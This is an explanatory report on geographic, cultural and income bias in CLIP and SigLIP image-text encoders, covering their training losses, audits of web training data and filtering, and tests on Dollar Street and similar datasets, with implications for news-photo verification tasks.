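# Cultural and Geographic Bias in CLIP-Style Image-Text Encoders and Its Effect on News Tasks

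## How CLIP-style encoders work and how they are used on news

A CLIP-style encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that learns from captioned pictures on the web to measure how well a text fits an image. The type is named after CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. Google DeepMind's SigLIP models are its best-known successors. These encoders mostly work inside other systems, where they search photo collections, turn images into input for chatbots, and help check whether a news photograph shows what its caption says.

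Most of the captioned pictures used to train CLIP-style encoders come from rich, English-speaking countries, and news tools that contain these encoders tend to do worse on photographs from other parts of the world. The imbalance in the training pictures does not necessarily cause this drop, because a news tool has many parts besides its encoder, and news photographs from Ethiopia may differ from American ones in sharpness, or in how much has been written about them online, as well as in what they show. Finding the encoder's share of the drop requires knowing what an encoder computes.

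### Embeddings and the similarity score

The image encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding with the same number of entries. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP models with 768-number embeddings to study cultural diversity. To compare a photograph with a caption, the software scales both embeddings to a vector length of one, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. The result is the similarity score, which equals the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings and is higher for a closer match.

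The score can range from −1 to 1, but even good matches score low. CLIP-filtering keeps only the web pairs above a chosen similarity threshold. Dataset builders have set that threshold between 0.243 and 0.3, so a score of 0.28 is respectable. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, note that this filtering discards most of the raw pairs. Scores from different encoders are also not directly comparable. For example, the cutoff for the best 30% of one large pool is 0.281 with a smaller CLIP model and 0.243 with a larger one.

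A photograph of Addis Ababa scores high with the words "Addis Ababa" only if training has placed their embeddings close together, since this procedure does not look up facts.

### What contrastive training rewards

Training uses batches of $N$ image-caption pairs, where $N$ may be 32,000. The embedding of image $i$ is $x_i$, and the embedding of its caption is $y_i$. The software scores every image against every caption, and training treats the $N$ original pairings as right and all the others as wrong. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, call this assumption noisy. For example, two photographs of the same football match may each fit the other's caption.

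CLIP minimizes the following quantity, the softmax loss:

$$L_{\text{softmax}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first fraction compares image $i$ with all $N$ captions and gives the share that goes to its own caption. The second compares caption $i$ with all $N$ images and gives the share that goes to its own image. The factor $t$, which is learned along with the model's other parameters, controls how much a small lead in similarity increases the lead in share.

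SigLIP replaces this with the sigmoid loss:

$$L_{\text{sigmoid}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 if image $i$ and caption $j belong together and −1 if they do not. With the softmax loss, the captions in a batch compete for each image, so one caption's probability can rise only if others fall. The sigmoid loss treats each of the $N^2$ pairs as a separate yes-or-no classification, so the term for one pair does not depend on the rest of the batch. The formula needs the extra number $b$ because nearly all pairs are non-matches. Training starts with $b$ at −10 and $t$ at 10, so an untrained model gives an unrelated pair (similarity near zero) a probability of about 1 in 22,000 of being a match. This is close to the true frequency in a batch of 32,000, which is 1 in 32,000.

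Zhai and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss worked clearly better in batches smaller than about 16,000, and that the gap closed above that size. The choice of loss should matter little for geography, because neither formula has a term for where a picture comes from and, as Pouget and colleagues point out, CLIP and SigLIP work on the same principle and differ only in the loss. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds further training tasks, such as writing captions and filling in hidden patches of an image. Its training data came from a collection covering 109 languages, but 90% of the training pairs were from English web pages.

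Both losses reward the encoder for telling apart captions in the same batch. If an image shows a flood in Dhaka and the other captions describe trainers, kittens and kitchen tiles, recognizing the flood is enough to pick the right caption. The encoder gains from distinguishing Dhaka from Chittagong only when a batch includes images and captions of both, and how often that happens depends on how much of the training data shows Bangladesh. This argument rests on the loss formulas, and training experiments are needed to measure how large the effect is.

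### Zero-shot classification

The commonest test of a finished encoder is zero-shot classification: labelling an image by choosing the candidate text with the highest similarity score, without any training on the task. Take a photograph of a demonstration and three candidates, "a protest in Nairobi", "a protest in Kampala" and "a protest in London", with similarity scores of 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20. CLIP multiplies the scores by about 100, the value its $t$ reached in training, which gives 28, 24 and 20. A softmax then raises $e$ to each of these powers and divides by the sum:

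$$\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{24}+e^{20}}\approx 98\%,\qquad \frac{e^{24}}{e^{28}+e^{24}+e^{20}}\approx 2\%,\qquad \frac{e^{20}}{e^{28}+e^{24}+e^{20}}\approx 0.03\%$$

The 98% comes from a similarity lead of only 0.04, because every 0.01 of similarity multiplies the odds between two candidates by about 2.7. If the score for Kampala rose from 0.24 to 0.29 and the others stayed the same, Kampala would rank first with 73%.

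Only differences between candidates affect the percentages. If photographs from some country scored 0.05 lower with every text, the percentages would stay the same, because the softmax cancels anything common to all candidates. (It also cancels SigLIP's $b$; *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that users of SigLIP typically apply a softmax for classification too, despite the different training loss.) The same uniform drop would cause errors in systems that compare the score with a fixed threshold. A region can therefore have low similarity scores without low accuracy, and good accuracy there does not prove that a threshold treats the region fairly.

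*No Filter* reports a damaging error of this kind. Given the names of 884 landmarks as candidates, a SigLIP model trained only on English image-text pairs labelled the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada. A model trained on pairs in all languages labelled it correctly.

### The original training set

CLIP's training data is known only in outline. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, OpenAI collected about 400 million image-text pairs from the public internet by searching for texts that matched one of roughly 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. The texts are in English. OpenAI never released the dataset, so outside researchers have had to use substitutes. Some retrain on LAION, an open collection that its builders filtered with CLIP. Others have tried to reconstruct the list of queries.

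The cap of 20,000 pairs per query only partly limits imbalance in the dataset. The 400 million pairs came from 500,000 queries, an average of 800 each, so the cap must have trimmed the most popular queries and left the others with whatever pairs were available on the web. For a town that is rarely photographed, there are few.

The *Model Card* that OpenAI published with CLIP says the training data skew towards "more developed nations, and younger, male users". OpenAI infers this from who is most connected to the internet and gives no count by country. The card also limits CLIP to English and places any deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope, but developers have deployed it anyway.

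### Four tasks on news photographs

Detecting out-of-context images means deciding whether an authentic photograph has a caption that misstates what, where, when or whom it shows. Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025), in *COVE*, report that such images made up more than 40% of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers verified in 2023, and *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes them as the largest single category. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a Nepali-English benchmark, distinguishes the task from forgery detection because the picture is genuine, so a search for edited pixels finds nothing. Two well-known detectors, RED-DOT and AITR, train a further network on CLIP embeddings of the image, the caption and evidence from the web. They are trained and tested on datasets such as NewsCLIPpings, which pairs news photographs with the wrong captions. More recently, Prasad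 and Chakravarthi (2026), in *MiD-VLM*, combine SigLIP's image and text embeddings with features from a second, image-only encoder and adapt a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text as input.

Image contextualization requires a system to identify a photograph's original date, place, people and event. COVE does this first and then uses the results to check the caption. It uses CLIP to compare the photograph with images from the web, and if the similarity passes a threshold, the web image's caption becomes evidence. It also uses CLIP to search an index of six million Wikidata entries (people, landmarks, products) for names whose text embeddings are close to the photograph's embedding, and filters the matches with further thresholds. Separate language models then caption the image and answer questions about its context. A weak CLIP match can therefore keep the right name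 from reaching the later stages, even when the language model has information about that person.

Matching photographs to articles is a task for picture desks and archives, and it can also serve contextualization. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) uses it when a reverse image search finds nothing. The team collected 88,859 articles, about 87% from *The New York Times* and the rest from *The Guardian*. A language model writes up to five short captions for each article, describing pictures that might illustrate it. A CLIP model that the team trained further with the softmax loss then ranks the articles by similarity to the photograph. Two more components built on frozen CLIP encoders reorder the list, one of them by scoring the image against sentences of the form "An image from" followed by a place. The date and location of the top-ranked article become the prediction for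 the photograph.

News captioning means writing a caption that names the people, place and event, usually with the article's text as input. The encoder supplies the visual features, and a language model writes the caption.

### The encoder inside a multimodal language model

Multimodal language models are increasingly used for all four tasks, and many of them contain the image network of a CLIP-style encoder without its text network. The image network produces an embedding for each small patch of the picture, a layer called a projector converts these embeddings into a form the language model can process, and the model processes them together with the words of the prompt. This design does not use a similarity score. *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) lists Kimi 2.5 among the open models with image encoders derived from SigLIP.

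The choice of encoder still affects how well such a system performs. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) joined 70 image encoders to three small language models and trained all 210 combinations in the same way. With one of the language models, Qwen2.5, the best SigLIP 2 encoder averaged 54.97 and OpenAI's CLIP averaged 49.76 over eleven benchmarks, none of which concerns news. An encoder's performance when tested alone was a poor predictor of the full model's performance. Linear probing, which trains a simple classifier on the encoder's output, had a rank correlation of only 0.48 to 0.59 with the full models' results. A geographic gap in an encoder tested alone is therefore a reason to look for a gap in the chatbot built on it, but a poor estimate of that gap's size.

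Some recent models have no separate encoder. Gemma 4 12B, for example, feeds patches of the picture almost directly to the language model (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026, *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*). In the paper's own small models, a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder made a large difference to reading. Seeing the document raised accuracy on digits in the answers from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points without it. Production models without an encoder have closed much of that gap through training. If a model without an encoder does badly on photographs from Nepal, a CLIP-style encoder cannot be the direct cause.

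### Geographic bias, cultural bias and stereotyping

Geographic bias is a systematic difference in a model's accuracy or scores depending on the country or region an image comes from. Cultural bias is a systematic difference depending on the customs, objects, places or people shown. Researchers often use geographic bias to measure cultural bias because images are easier to label by country than by culture, but the two can easily differ. A photograph of a Diwali procession in Leicester counts as British in a geographic test, but in a cultural test it measures knowledge of an Indian festival. A hotel lobby in Nairobi may look exactly like one in Toronto. Income can also affect the results. *Biases in large image text AI model favor wealthier Western perspectives* (University of Michigan, 2023) includes a photograph of a man filling a plastic bucket at a riverbank, which has as much to do with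 poverty as with any country's customs.

Stereotyping of social groups is a separate fault. Earlier studies that Hong and colleagues summarize found that CLIP labelled images of Black people as non-human more often than images of other groups, and associated images of white people more strongly with being "American". Accuracy figures may not reveal this. In OpenAI's tests, CLIP classified gender correctly more than 96% of the time for every racial category, with the lowest accuracy for "White", but the same model showed significant disparities by race and gender when the candidate labels included crimes and animals. The remedies also differ. The filters that Tschannen and colleagues applied to reduce bias in SigLIP 2 deal with sensitive attributes of people, and don't guarantee more pictures from Africa. The faults can still affect the same news task, since a model that associates white people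 with being American may well use race to guess where a photograph was taken.

In this report, "Western" means North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand unless a study defines it otherwise. Definitions vary between studies, and sometimes within one. *No Filter* counts North America and Europe as Western for household objects, but its landmark examples compare English-speaking countries with all others. One of its test sets, GeoDE, groups all the Americas into one region and has no region for South Asia. The COVE paper leaves "Western" undefined and contrasts it with East Africa and South Asia, while the NewsRECON paper refers to non-Western regions, "particularly India and East Africa". Poland is therefore Western in *No Filter*'s household-object comparison but not under this report's definition, and Japan and Brazil hardly appear in the news comparisons. Because of these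 differences, a ten-point gap between "Western" and "non-Western" images in one study and a five-point gap in another may describe the same encoder.

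## Audits of the training data: where the images come from and what filters remove

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so auditors study the open collections that other developers use. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) counted image-text pairs by country in three of them. Re-LAION2B-en is the English part of LAION, cleaned for safety by its builders. DataComp1B has roughly a billion pairs, and CC12M has 12 million that Google gathered with its own crawlers. The team identified countries from the captions because web images seldom carry reliable location data and web addresses are often a poor guide to location.

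### Which countries the captions name

Basu and colleagues picked 20 things that exist almost everywhere, including houses, kitchens, roads, beaches, cars, flags and wedding dresses. They avoided food and festivals, which vary between cultures, so the counts are evidence about geographic bias more than cultural bias. For each thing, they selected up to a million English image-text pairs per dataset with the word in the caption.

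A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then assigned the captions to countries. It first extracted the place name from each caption, if there was one. Software looked up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of the world's places, and the model reread the caption with these candidates and chose a country. The lookup helps with names like Cambridge, a town in both England and the United States, and the caption's wording helps distinguish the city of Buffalo from the animal. On 5,000 LAION captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the method assigned were right, and it found 93% of those it should have found. It did about as well on 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about places in ten small economies, such as Botswana and Tajikistan, so low counts for such countries are unlikely to come from the model failing to recognize their towns.

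A caption with the word "house" may belong to a picture of the people who live there, with no house visible. The researchers therefore paid crowd workers to label about 600 images per object, trained a classifier on the labels, and dropped pairs in which the object was not visible. The classifier uses CLIP's image embeddings, so some of CLIP's errors may have affected the audit.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0% of the captions that name a place. Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounts for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. The table shows the percentage for each continent in the three English datasets and in three other languages in LAION.

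| Continent | Re-LAION, English | DataComp1B | CC12M | Re-LAION, Spanish | Re-LAION, Japanese | Re-LAION, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 40.9 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 17.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 70.4 | 92.6 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
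| South America | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 26.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

A country's share rises with its total GDP, with a correlation of 0.82. In Re-LAION2B-en, the correlation is only 0.26 for population and 0.22 for GDP per head. Houses are the exception, with a GDP correlation of 0.28. Europe has 61% of the house captions that name a place, and one sample caption advertises a detached house in Rochester, which suggests that British estate agents' listings make up much of this part of the data.

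Rich countries also have more cars and hotels, so uneven counts may reflect real differences between countries. For eight of the 20 things, Basu and colleagues compared the dataset with outside statistics, such as each country's number of households or length of coastline. In Re-LAION2B-en, 33.8% of countries had less than two-thirds of the share expected from these statistics, and 32.4% had more than one and a half times that share. The United States was consistently above its expected share, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often below theirs. Some of the statistics are crude proxies, such as jewellery exports for jewellery and average elevation for mountains. The number of households is a better proxy for houses, and by that measure houses were underrepresented for 47.5% of countries.

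Each continent's share varies with the language of the captions. South America accounts for 26.4% of Spanish captions, and Asia for more than 90% of Hindi ones. Africa's share is no higher in any of these languages, none of which is a major language there. It might be higher in French, Arabic or Swahili captions, but Swahili captions are scarce. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found that Swahili pages supplied 0.046% of the 100 billion pairs they collected at Google.

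### More images, but not always more variety

An encoder might learn more from a few hundred varied pictures of a country than from thousands of similar ones. To measure variety, Basu and colleagues took all $N$ images of one thing in one country, computed the similarity between every two of them from CLIP embeddings, and divided the resulting table of similarities by $N$. From the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of that table they calculated the Vendi score:

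$$\text{Vendi score}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 if all $N$ images are identical and $N$ if no two have anything in common, so it works as an effective number of different pictures. Re-LAION2B-en has 715 images of Norwegian roads, with a score of 8.82, and 274 of Mexican roads, with a score of 13.98. The Norwegian pictures mostly show roads running through scenery, while the Mexican ones include people and traffic and have captions that mention the police and migrants. Across countries, the rank correlation between the number of images and their variety averages 0.54 in Re-LAION2B-en and 0.67 in DataComp1B.

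Low image counts therefore do not prove that an encoder was trained on only one kind of scene from a country. Mexico's pictures may be more useful than Norway's for recognizing news photographs, but they may also lead an encoder to associate Mexico with police and migration. The score also depends on CLIP, so if CLIP gives Ethiopian roads similar embeddings because it was trained on few pictures of them, the score will understate how much those roads vary.

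### What a caption count misses

More than half of the captions name no place (55.1% in Re-LAION2B-en, 57.6% in DataComp1B and 58.0% in CC12M). In Re-LAION2B-en the figure is 17% for hotels and 83% for kitchens. The country shares above describe only the captions that name a place. The other captions may differ because people tend to leave out a location that their readers take for granted. One sample caption without a location advertises a two-bedroom apartment for $3,285, which is more likely to be an American listing than a Kenyan one. If many of the captions without a location are like this one, the true American share is higher than the counted share.

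The place named in a caption may also differ from the place where someone took the photograph. The method assigns a caption describing a framed "American flag" to the United States, wherever the flag hangs. Software that guesses locations from the pixels does not yet solve this problem. GeoCLIP, the best of the specialized tools that Basu and colleagues tried, matched the caption's country for 40% of house pictures and 20% of kitchen pictures.

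Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, repeated the count using fixed rules instead of a language model, matching captions in five collections, including DataComp1B and CC12M, against a list of 3,413 country names, nationalities and cities. A country's share of the captions again correlated with its share of world GDP, with an average rank correlation of 0.778. Europe, North America and Oceania together accounted for 61% to 77% of the located captions, close to the 72% to 78% in the table above. But the United States accounted for only 13.55% of DataComp1B, and the top three countries in each collection accounted for 27% to 38%, well below the earlier 48%.

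Part of this difference comes from counting all captions instead of 20 selected things. The list also has only 294 city entries, so it misses most captions that name only a small town, as American captions often do. In CC12M, Iceland came first with 10.24%, just ahead of the United States. This is probably a matching error, because the list includes country names in German, and the German for Iceland is "Island". An English caption about any island could count as Icelandic. Two very different methods both found the association with GDP, so it is more reliable than any single country's percentage.

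Nayeem and Rafiei also compared Wikipedia captions across languages. The American share fell from 20.0% in English to 8.5% in a mix of French, German, Spanish and Japanese, but the world's ten largest economies still accounted for 53.5% of the mix. Adding these four languages would spread the data across a larger number of rich countries but do little to increase coverage of poor ones.

### CLIP-filtering, step by step

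Re-LAION2B-en and DataComp1B were both filtered with CLIP, so counting their captions cannot separate the unevenness of the web from any that the filter added.

1. The builders take a snapshot of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive, and collect every image that has alt text, the description a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. DataComp's pool has 12.8 billion such pairs.
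2. They download the images and remove duplicates and material that automatic classifiers flag as sexual or abusive. LAION's builders also drop very short texts and extreme image sizes.
3. An existing CLIP model scores each pair, and the software discards those below the chosen threshold.
4. Developers train a new model on what is left.

Filtering is useful because many sites write alt text for search engines instead of readers, or enter a word such as "image". CLIP scores how well each text fits its image, and the builders chose the score threshold because it improved the next model's results on a set of benchmarks, mostly for recognizing common objects. The process doesn't include a check on how filtering changes the mix of countries in the data.

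DataComp released its unfiltered pool, CommonPool, so the data can be compared before and after filtering. In May 2024, Hong and colleagues did this with the pool's small version, which has 12.8 million pairs. DataComp's threshold of 0.243 kept the top 30%, or 3.84 million pairs. They then calculated the pass rate for each group they studied, meaning the share of the group's pairs that the filter kept.

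### Who passes the filter

English had the highest pass rate, 0.48, in a random sample of 100,000 pairs. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese came next, and pairs in languages that were rarer in the pool tended to pass less often. Much of this was predictable, since a model trained on English captions cannot score Thai ones reliably. The filter discards a low-scoring Thai pair whether its caption is wrong or CLIP cannot process it.

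Hong and colleagues estimated where the data came from in two ways. First, they grouped all 12.8 million pairs by the ending of the web address, such as .de or .jp, and kept the endings with at least 10,000 pairs. The endings whose pairs passed the filter most often belonged mainly to Western countries, and those whose pairs passed least often belonged mainly to non-Western ones. They defined "Western" using a published list of rich Western countries. Second, they looked up the server locations of about 200,000 websites, which covered 770,000 pairs. Most of the data came from servers in the United States, and data from Western servers passed more often.

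The researchers also examined popular news sites with at least 200 pairs each in the pool. As a group, these outlets scored above the average for all websites, but American and British outlets had much higher pass rates than outlets elsewhere, and non-Western outlets were prominent among the sites with the lowest rates. *The New York Times* scored well above average. Filtering therefore increases the share of training data that comes from this newspaper, which supplies most of the articles in NewsRECON.

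The outlets came from a list that its compilers describe as covering US news domains. The foreign outlets on it probably have American readers, and a local paper in Addis Ababa or Kathmandu might do worse than they did. This is a guess, but it suggests that the measured gap is not exaggerated.

Hong and colleagues also sorted some 94,000 websites by subject with a commercial classification service. The News and Media category had a pass rate below the overall average of 0.30, which they suggest is because it includes a wider range of sites than the popular outlets. The style of news captions may be another reason. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next, and their captions usually list what is in the picture. News captions often give names, dates and events that can't be identified from the image alone, and CLIP has little basis for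 scoring these unless the people or places are famous.

A filter can favour Western websites without favouring white faces. For pictures of single faces, Hong and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to match each face to the most similar ones in a reference set whose subjects had stated their race. Faces matched to Black subjects passed the filter most often, followed by those matched to Latino, white and Asian subjects.

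### The arithmetic of amplification

Let $s_g$ be a group's share of the raw pool and $p_g$ its pass rate. Its share of the filtered data, $s'_g$, is

$$s'_g=\frac{s_g\,p_g}{\sum_h s_h\,p_h}$$

The sum runs over all groups and equals the overall pass rate, which DataComp's threshold fixes at 0.30. A group's share grows if its pass rate is above 0.30 and shrinks if it is below.

English made up 35.5% of the raw pool. Wang and colleagues got 35.4% for their own, much larger collection, which they sorted by the language setting of the web page instead of the text of the caption, so the figure is probably close to right for the web as a whole. After filtering, the share of English is

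$$\frac{0.355\times 0.48}{0.30}\approx 57\%$$

Pairs in languages other than English fall from 64.5% of the data to about 43%, which implies that 20% of them pass the filtering. The ratio of English pairs to all others rises from 0.55 to 1.3 because English pairs pass at 2.4 times the rate of the rest.

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where a group that is already small in the raw data also passes the filter at a lower rate. They found this for languages and, to a lesser extent, for gender. Among images with one detected face, a commercial face-analysis service labelled 42% more faces male than female before filtering and 64% more after, although the pass rates for male and female faces differed by only 3.8 percentage points.

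### Text inside the picture

CLIP filtering is meant to reward captions that describe the image, but it can also reward captions that repeat words printed in it, such as a book's title under a photograph of its cover. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion LAION images and found text in 54.6% of them. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% when near-matches were counted to allow for recognition errors.

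Lin and colleagues painted over the writing in the images and scored the pairs again with OpenAI's smaller CLIP model. The average for images with writing fell from 0.336 to 0.297. As a control for the damage, they painted over patches copied from other images' text areas, which lowered the average only to 0.326. The writing therefore added about 0.03 on average, enough to determine whether many pairs near LAION's threshold of 0.28 were kept, though some pairs scored higher without it. LAION had already been filtered when they examined it, so the 54.6% partly reflects the filter's tendency to keep images with writing and should not be taken as the rate for the web.

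Lin and colleagues did not compare regions, but their finding may help explain the regional pass rates. A model trained on English captions has been trained on far more examples of "BREAKING NEWS" than of the same words in Amharic or Nepali script, so a British television still might gain 0.03 from its on-screen headline while an Ethiopian one gains nothing. Repeating the painting-over test separately for each script and country would show whether this conjecture is right. If it is, the regional gap should narrow once the writing is painted over.

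### How much of the gap the filter explains

A lower pass rate for a country could mean that CLIP is biased against its pictures, or that websites there have worse alt text, in which case even a perfect filter would discard more of their pairs. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and make no causal claim. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people who read the language whether each caption fits its image, then compare pass rates among pairs of equal quality.

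The geographic labels are also rough. The count by web address assigns no country to a Kenyan newspaper with a .com address, and the count by server location labels it American if it rents a server in Virginia. Some large sites respond from the server nearest the user, so the researchers' own location may have inflated the American total. These errors mix Western and non-Western sites, which would normally make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

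The most important qualification is that much of the apparent preference for Western countries is a preference for English. When Hong and colleagues repeated the analysis on English text alone, the gap between Western and non-Western sources shrank, and some non-Western regions had high pass rates, though many still had low ones. The remaining gap matters more for news photographs with English captions, but it is also the hardest to separate from differences in alt text.

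The later audits suggest that most of the shortage of African pictures with English captions comes from the web itself rather than the filter. Africa's share of located captions is 3.9% in CC12M, which predates CLIP-filtering, and 3.7% in both of the CLIP-filtered datasets. The imbalance is also too large for the filter alone to be a likely explanation. In Re-LAION2B-en, North America's share is nearly twelve times Africa's. Even if the filter had favoured North America by the full factor of 2.4 that separates English from other languages, the ratio before filtering would have been almost five to one. These comparisons are rough, since CC12M comes from a different crawl, and indirect, since neither Basu and colleagues nor Nayeem and Rafiei measured a pool before and after filtering.

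The filter may still do harm that a count of countries would miss, because it can remove the less familiar pictures from each country and keep the rest. Wang and colleagues' experiments give some support to this, since models trained on CLIP-filtered English pairs did worse on tests of cultural diversity than those trained on unfiltered ones. Newer methods that let a model filter its own training data run a similar risk. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns that self-filtering tends to select samples that confirm what the model has already learned, and its own method mixes in other data to counter this.

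The same paper suggests filtering different groups at different levels. By the formula above, keeping the top 30% of each country's pairs would leave every country's share unchanged. It would also require knowing each pair's country, which more than half of the captions do not indicate.

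## Tests of finished encoders on images from many countries

Africa accounts for a small share of the training captions, which would do little harm if an encoder could learn what a kitchen in Malawi looks like from kitchens in Ohio. Researchers check this by running finished encoders on photographs from many countries. Some compare accuracy or average similarity scores between groups of images. Others measure which faces and words an encoder places close together, or try to predict a photograph's country from its embedding. These tests don't need the training data, so they work on OpenAI's CLIP as well as on open models.

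### Five test sets

Pouget and colleagues used all five of the sets below in *No Filter*.

| Test set | Size | Source of the images | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 38,479 images | Homes in 63 countries | About 290 household items and activities, with each household's income |
| GeoDE | 61,940 images | Crowd workers in six world regions | 40 kinds of object |
| Google Landmarks v2 (subset) | 1,542 images | Freely licensed photographs | 884 landmarks in 84 countries |
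| MaRVL | Five languages | Native speakers | Concepts the speakers chose, with pictures of them |
| Crossmodal-3600 | 3,600 images, 261,375 captions | Open Images, an older collection | 100 images for each of 36 languages |

Of these image sets, only Dollar Street records household income, so it can show whether an encoder recognizes the same item in rich and poor homes. GeoDE compares the same kinds of objects across regions, but they are easy to recognize. A SigLIP model trained only on English image-text pairs labels 91.8% of the images correctly, which leaves little room for a regional gap. Google Landmarks comes closest to news work because the encoder has to match a photograph to the name of a particular place. The same model gets 43.8% right when choosing from 884 names. However, the set averages only 18 photographs per country, so the result for any one country is unreliable.

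MaRVL is the only set designed around culture from the start. Speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose both the concepts and the images, so they were not limited to concepts from an English list.

Crossmodal-3600 mostly measures language, although it looks like a test of geography. Pouget and colleagues inspected its images and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Cars appear in 12% of the images for the Arab world. The encoders did better with captions translated from other languages than with the original English ones, apparently because the non-English captions were more detailed. A high score for one language may therefore reflect only how much detail its annotators wrote.

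The other sets sort images by country, region or income and use those categories as a proxy for culture. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge this and do not define cultural diversity.

### Household income, accuracy and similarity

The most direct measure is zero-shot accuracy within each group of images. Pouget and colleagues matched 96 Dollar Street topics to categories in ImageNet, a standard object-recognition benchmark, which gave them 21,536 usable images. Their English-only SigLIP model correctly classified 29.9% of the images from households with less than $200 a month and 62.4% of those from households with $1,998 or more.

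Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, had earlier found the same pattern in CLIP's similarity scores. They removed 19 subjective topics, such as "most loved item", from Dollar Street and scored each remaining photograph against its own topic, written as a sentence such as "This is a photo of a toilet". They averaged the scores within each of four income groups, which had roughly equal numbers of images. The incomes are estimates of monthly consumption per adult, adjusted for local prices.

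| Monthly income (US$) | CLIP, small (B/32) | CLIP, large (L/14) | LAION-trained CLIP (G/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–195 | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| 195–685 | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| 694–1,998 | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 |
| 2,001–19,671 | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 |

The scores level off at a household income of around $700 a month, so the gap is mainly between poor households and everyone else. Factors other than income also matter a lot, since the rank correlation between income and the small model's score for individual images is only 0.35.

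Lower average scores do not necessarily mean more mistakes, because an image keeps the same zero-shot label if its scores for all labels fall equally. The accuracy figures above rule out such a uniform drop as the full explanation, at least for SigLIP. But even a uniform drop would affect search, because the photographs with reduced scores would rank lower against others.

For each topic with $N$ photographs, Nwatu and colleagues also took the $N$ images that CLIP scored highest in the whole dataset and counted how many showed that topic. CLIP missed 86.5% of the images from the poorest group. For toilet paper, it found 7.3% of the photographs from the poorest group, 36.7% and 69.9% from the two middle groups, and 86.5% from the richest. The general trend held for 137 of the 199 topics that had images from all four groups. A picture desk that searches its archive with CLIP ranks photographs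 in much the same way, so it would tend to see photographs from richer households first.

Some of these misses come from the labels. Dollar Street's "toilet paper" includes grass, leaves, newspaper and water, because that is what some families use. An encoder that gives a picture of grass a low score for "toilet paper" recognizes the object reasonably well but not its use, and the test counts this as an error. GeoDE's organizers had a related problem when collecting images. According to Nwatu and colleagues, they received few pictures of stoves until they clarified the definition, because workers did not always consider their own cooking appliances to be stoves. The labels can also make an encoder look more accurate than it is. CLIP gives photographs on the topic "get water" fairly high scores if a lake or a puddle is visible, whether or not anyone is fetching water.

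### Income or region?

Most of Dollar Street's European households are in the two richer income groups, and about half of its African ones are in the two poorer groups. Comparing Africa with Europe in this dataset therefore largely means comparing poor homes with rich ones. Of the ten countries where CLIP missed the most images, seven are African countries with low average incomes. Most of the ten countries where CLIP did best have high incomes, but Guatemala is an exception. Some country results are also less reliable than others, because India has 4,704 images while Canada has 45, all from one household.

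The embeddings give some reason to think income matters more. Nwatu and colleagues averaged CLIP's image embeddings for toilets, backyards, beds and floors in Nigeria, Colombia and India. The averages for poor homes tended to resemble one another across the three countries and to differ from those for rich homes. In a wider comparison, the embeddings of beds in poor Malawian homes were close to those of walls in rich French homes. This evidence is weak because CLIP is both the model under test and the measure of resemblance. It may group these scenes together just because they were rare in its training data.

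A better test would compare households with the same income in different countries, but Dollar Street has too few homes per country to do this well. The cause of the gap matters for news because a gap that comes from improvised household goods need not appear in a photograph of a press conference in Nairobi, while one that comes from unfamiliarity with Kenya should.

### Associations between faces and words

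An association test measures whether an encoder places one group of people closer than another to certain words. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the embeddings of two groups of faces, and $A$ and $B$ the embeddings of two sets of words. For a single face $w$, the association is its average similarity to the words in $A$ minus its average similarity to the words in $B$:

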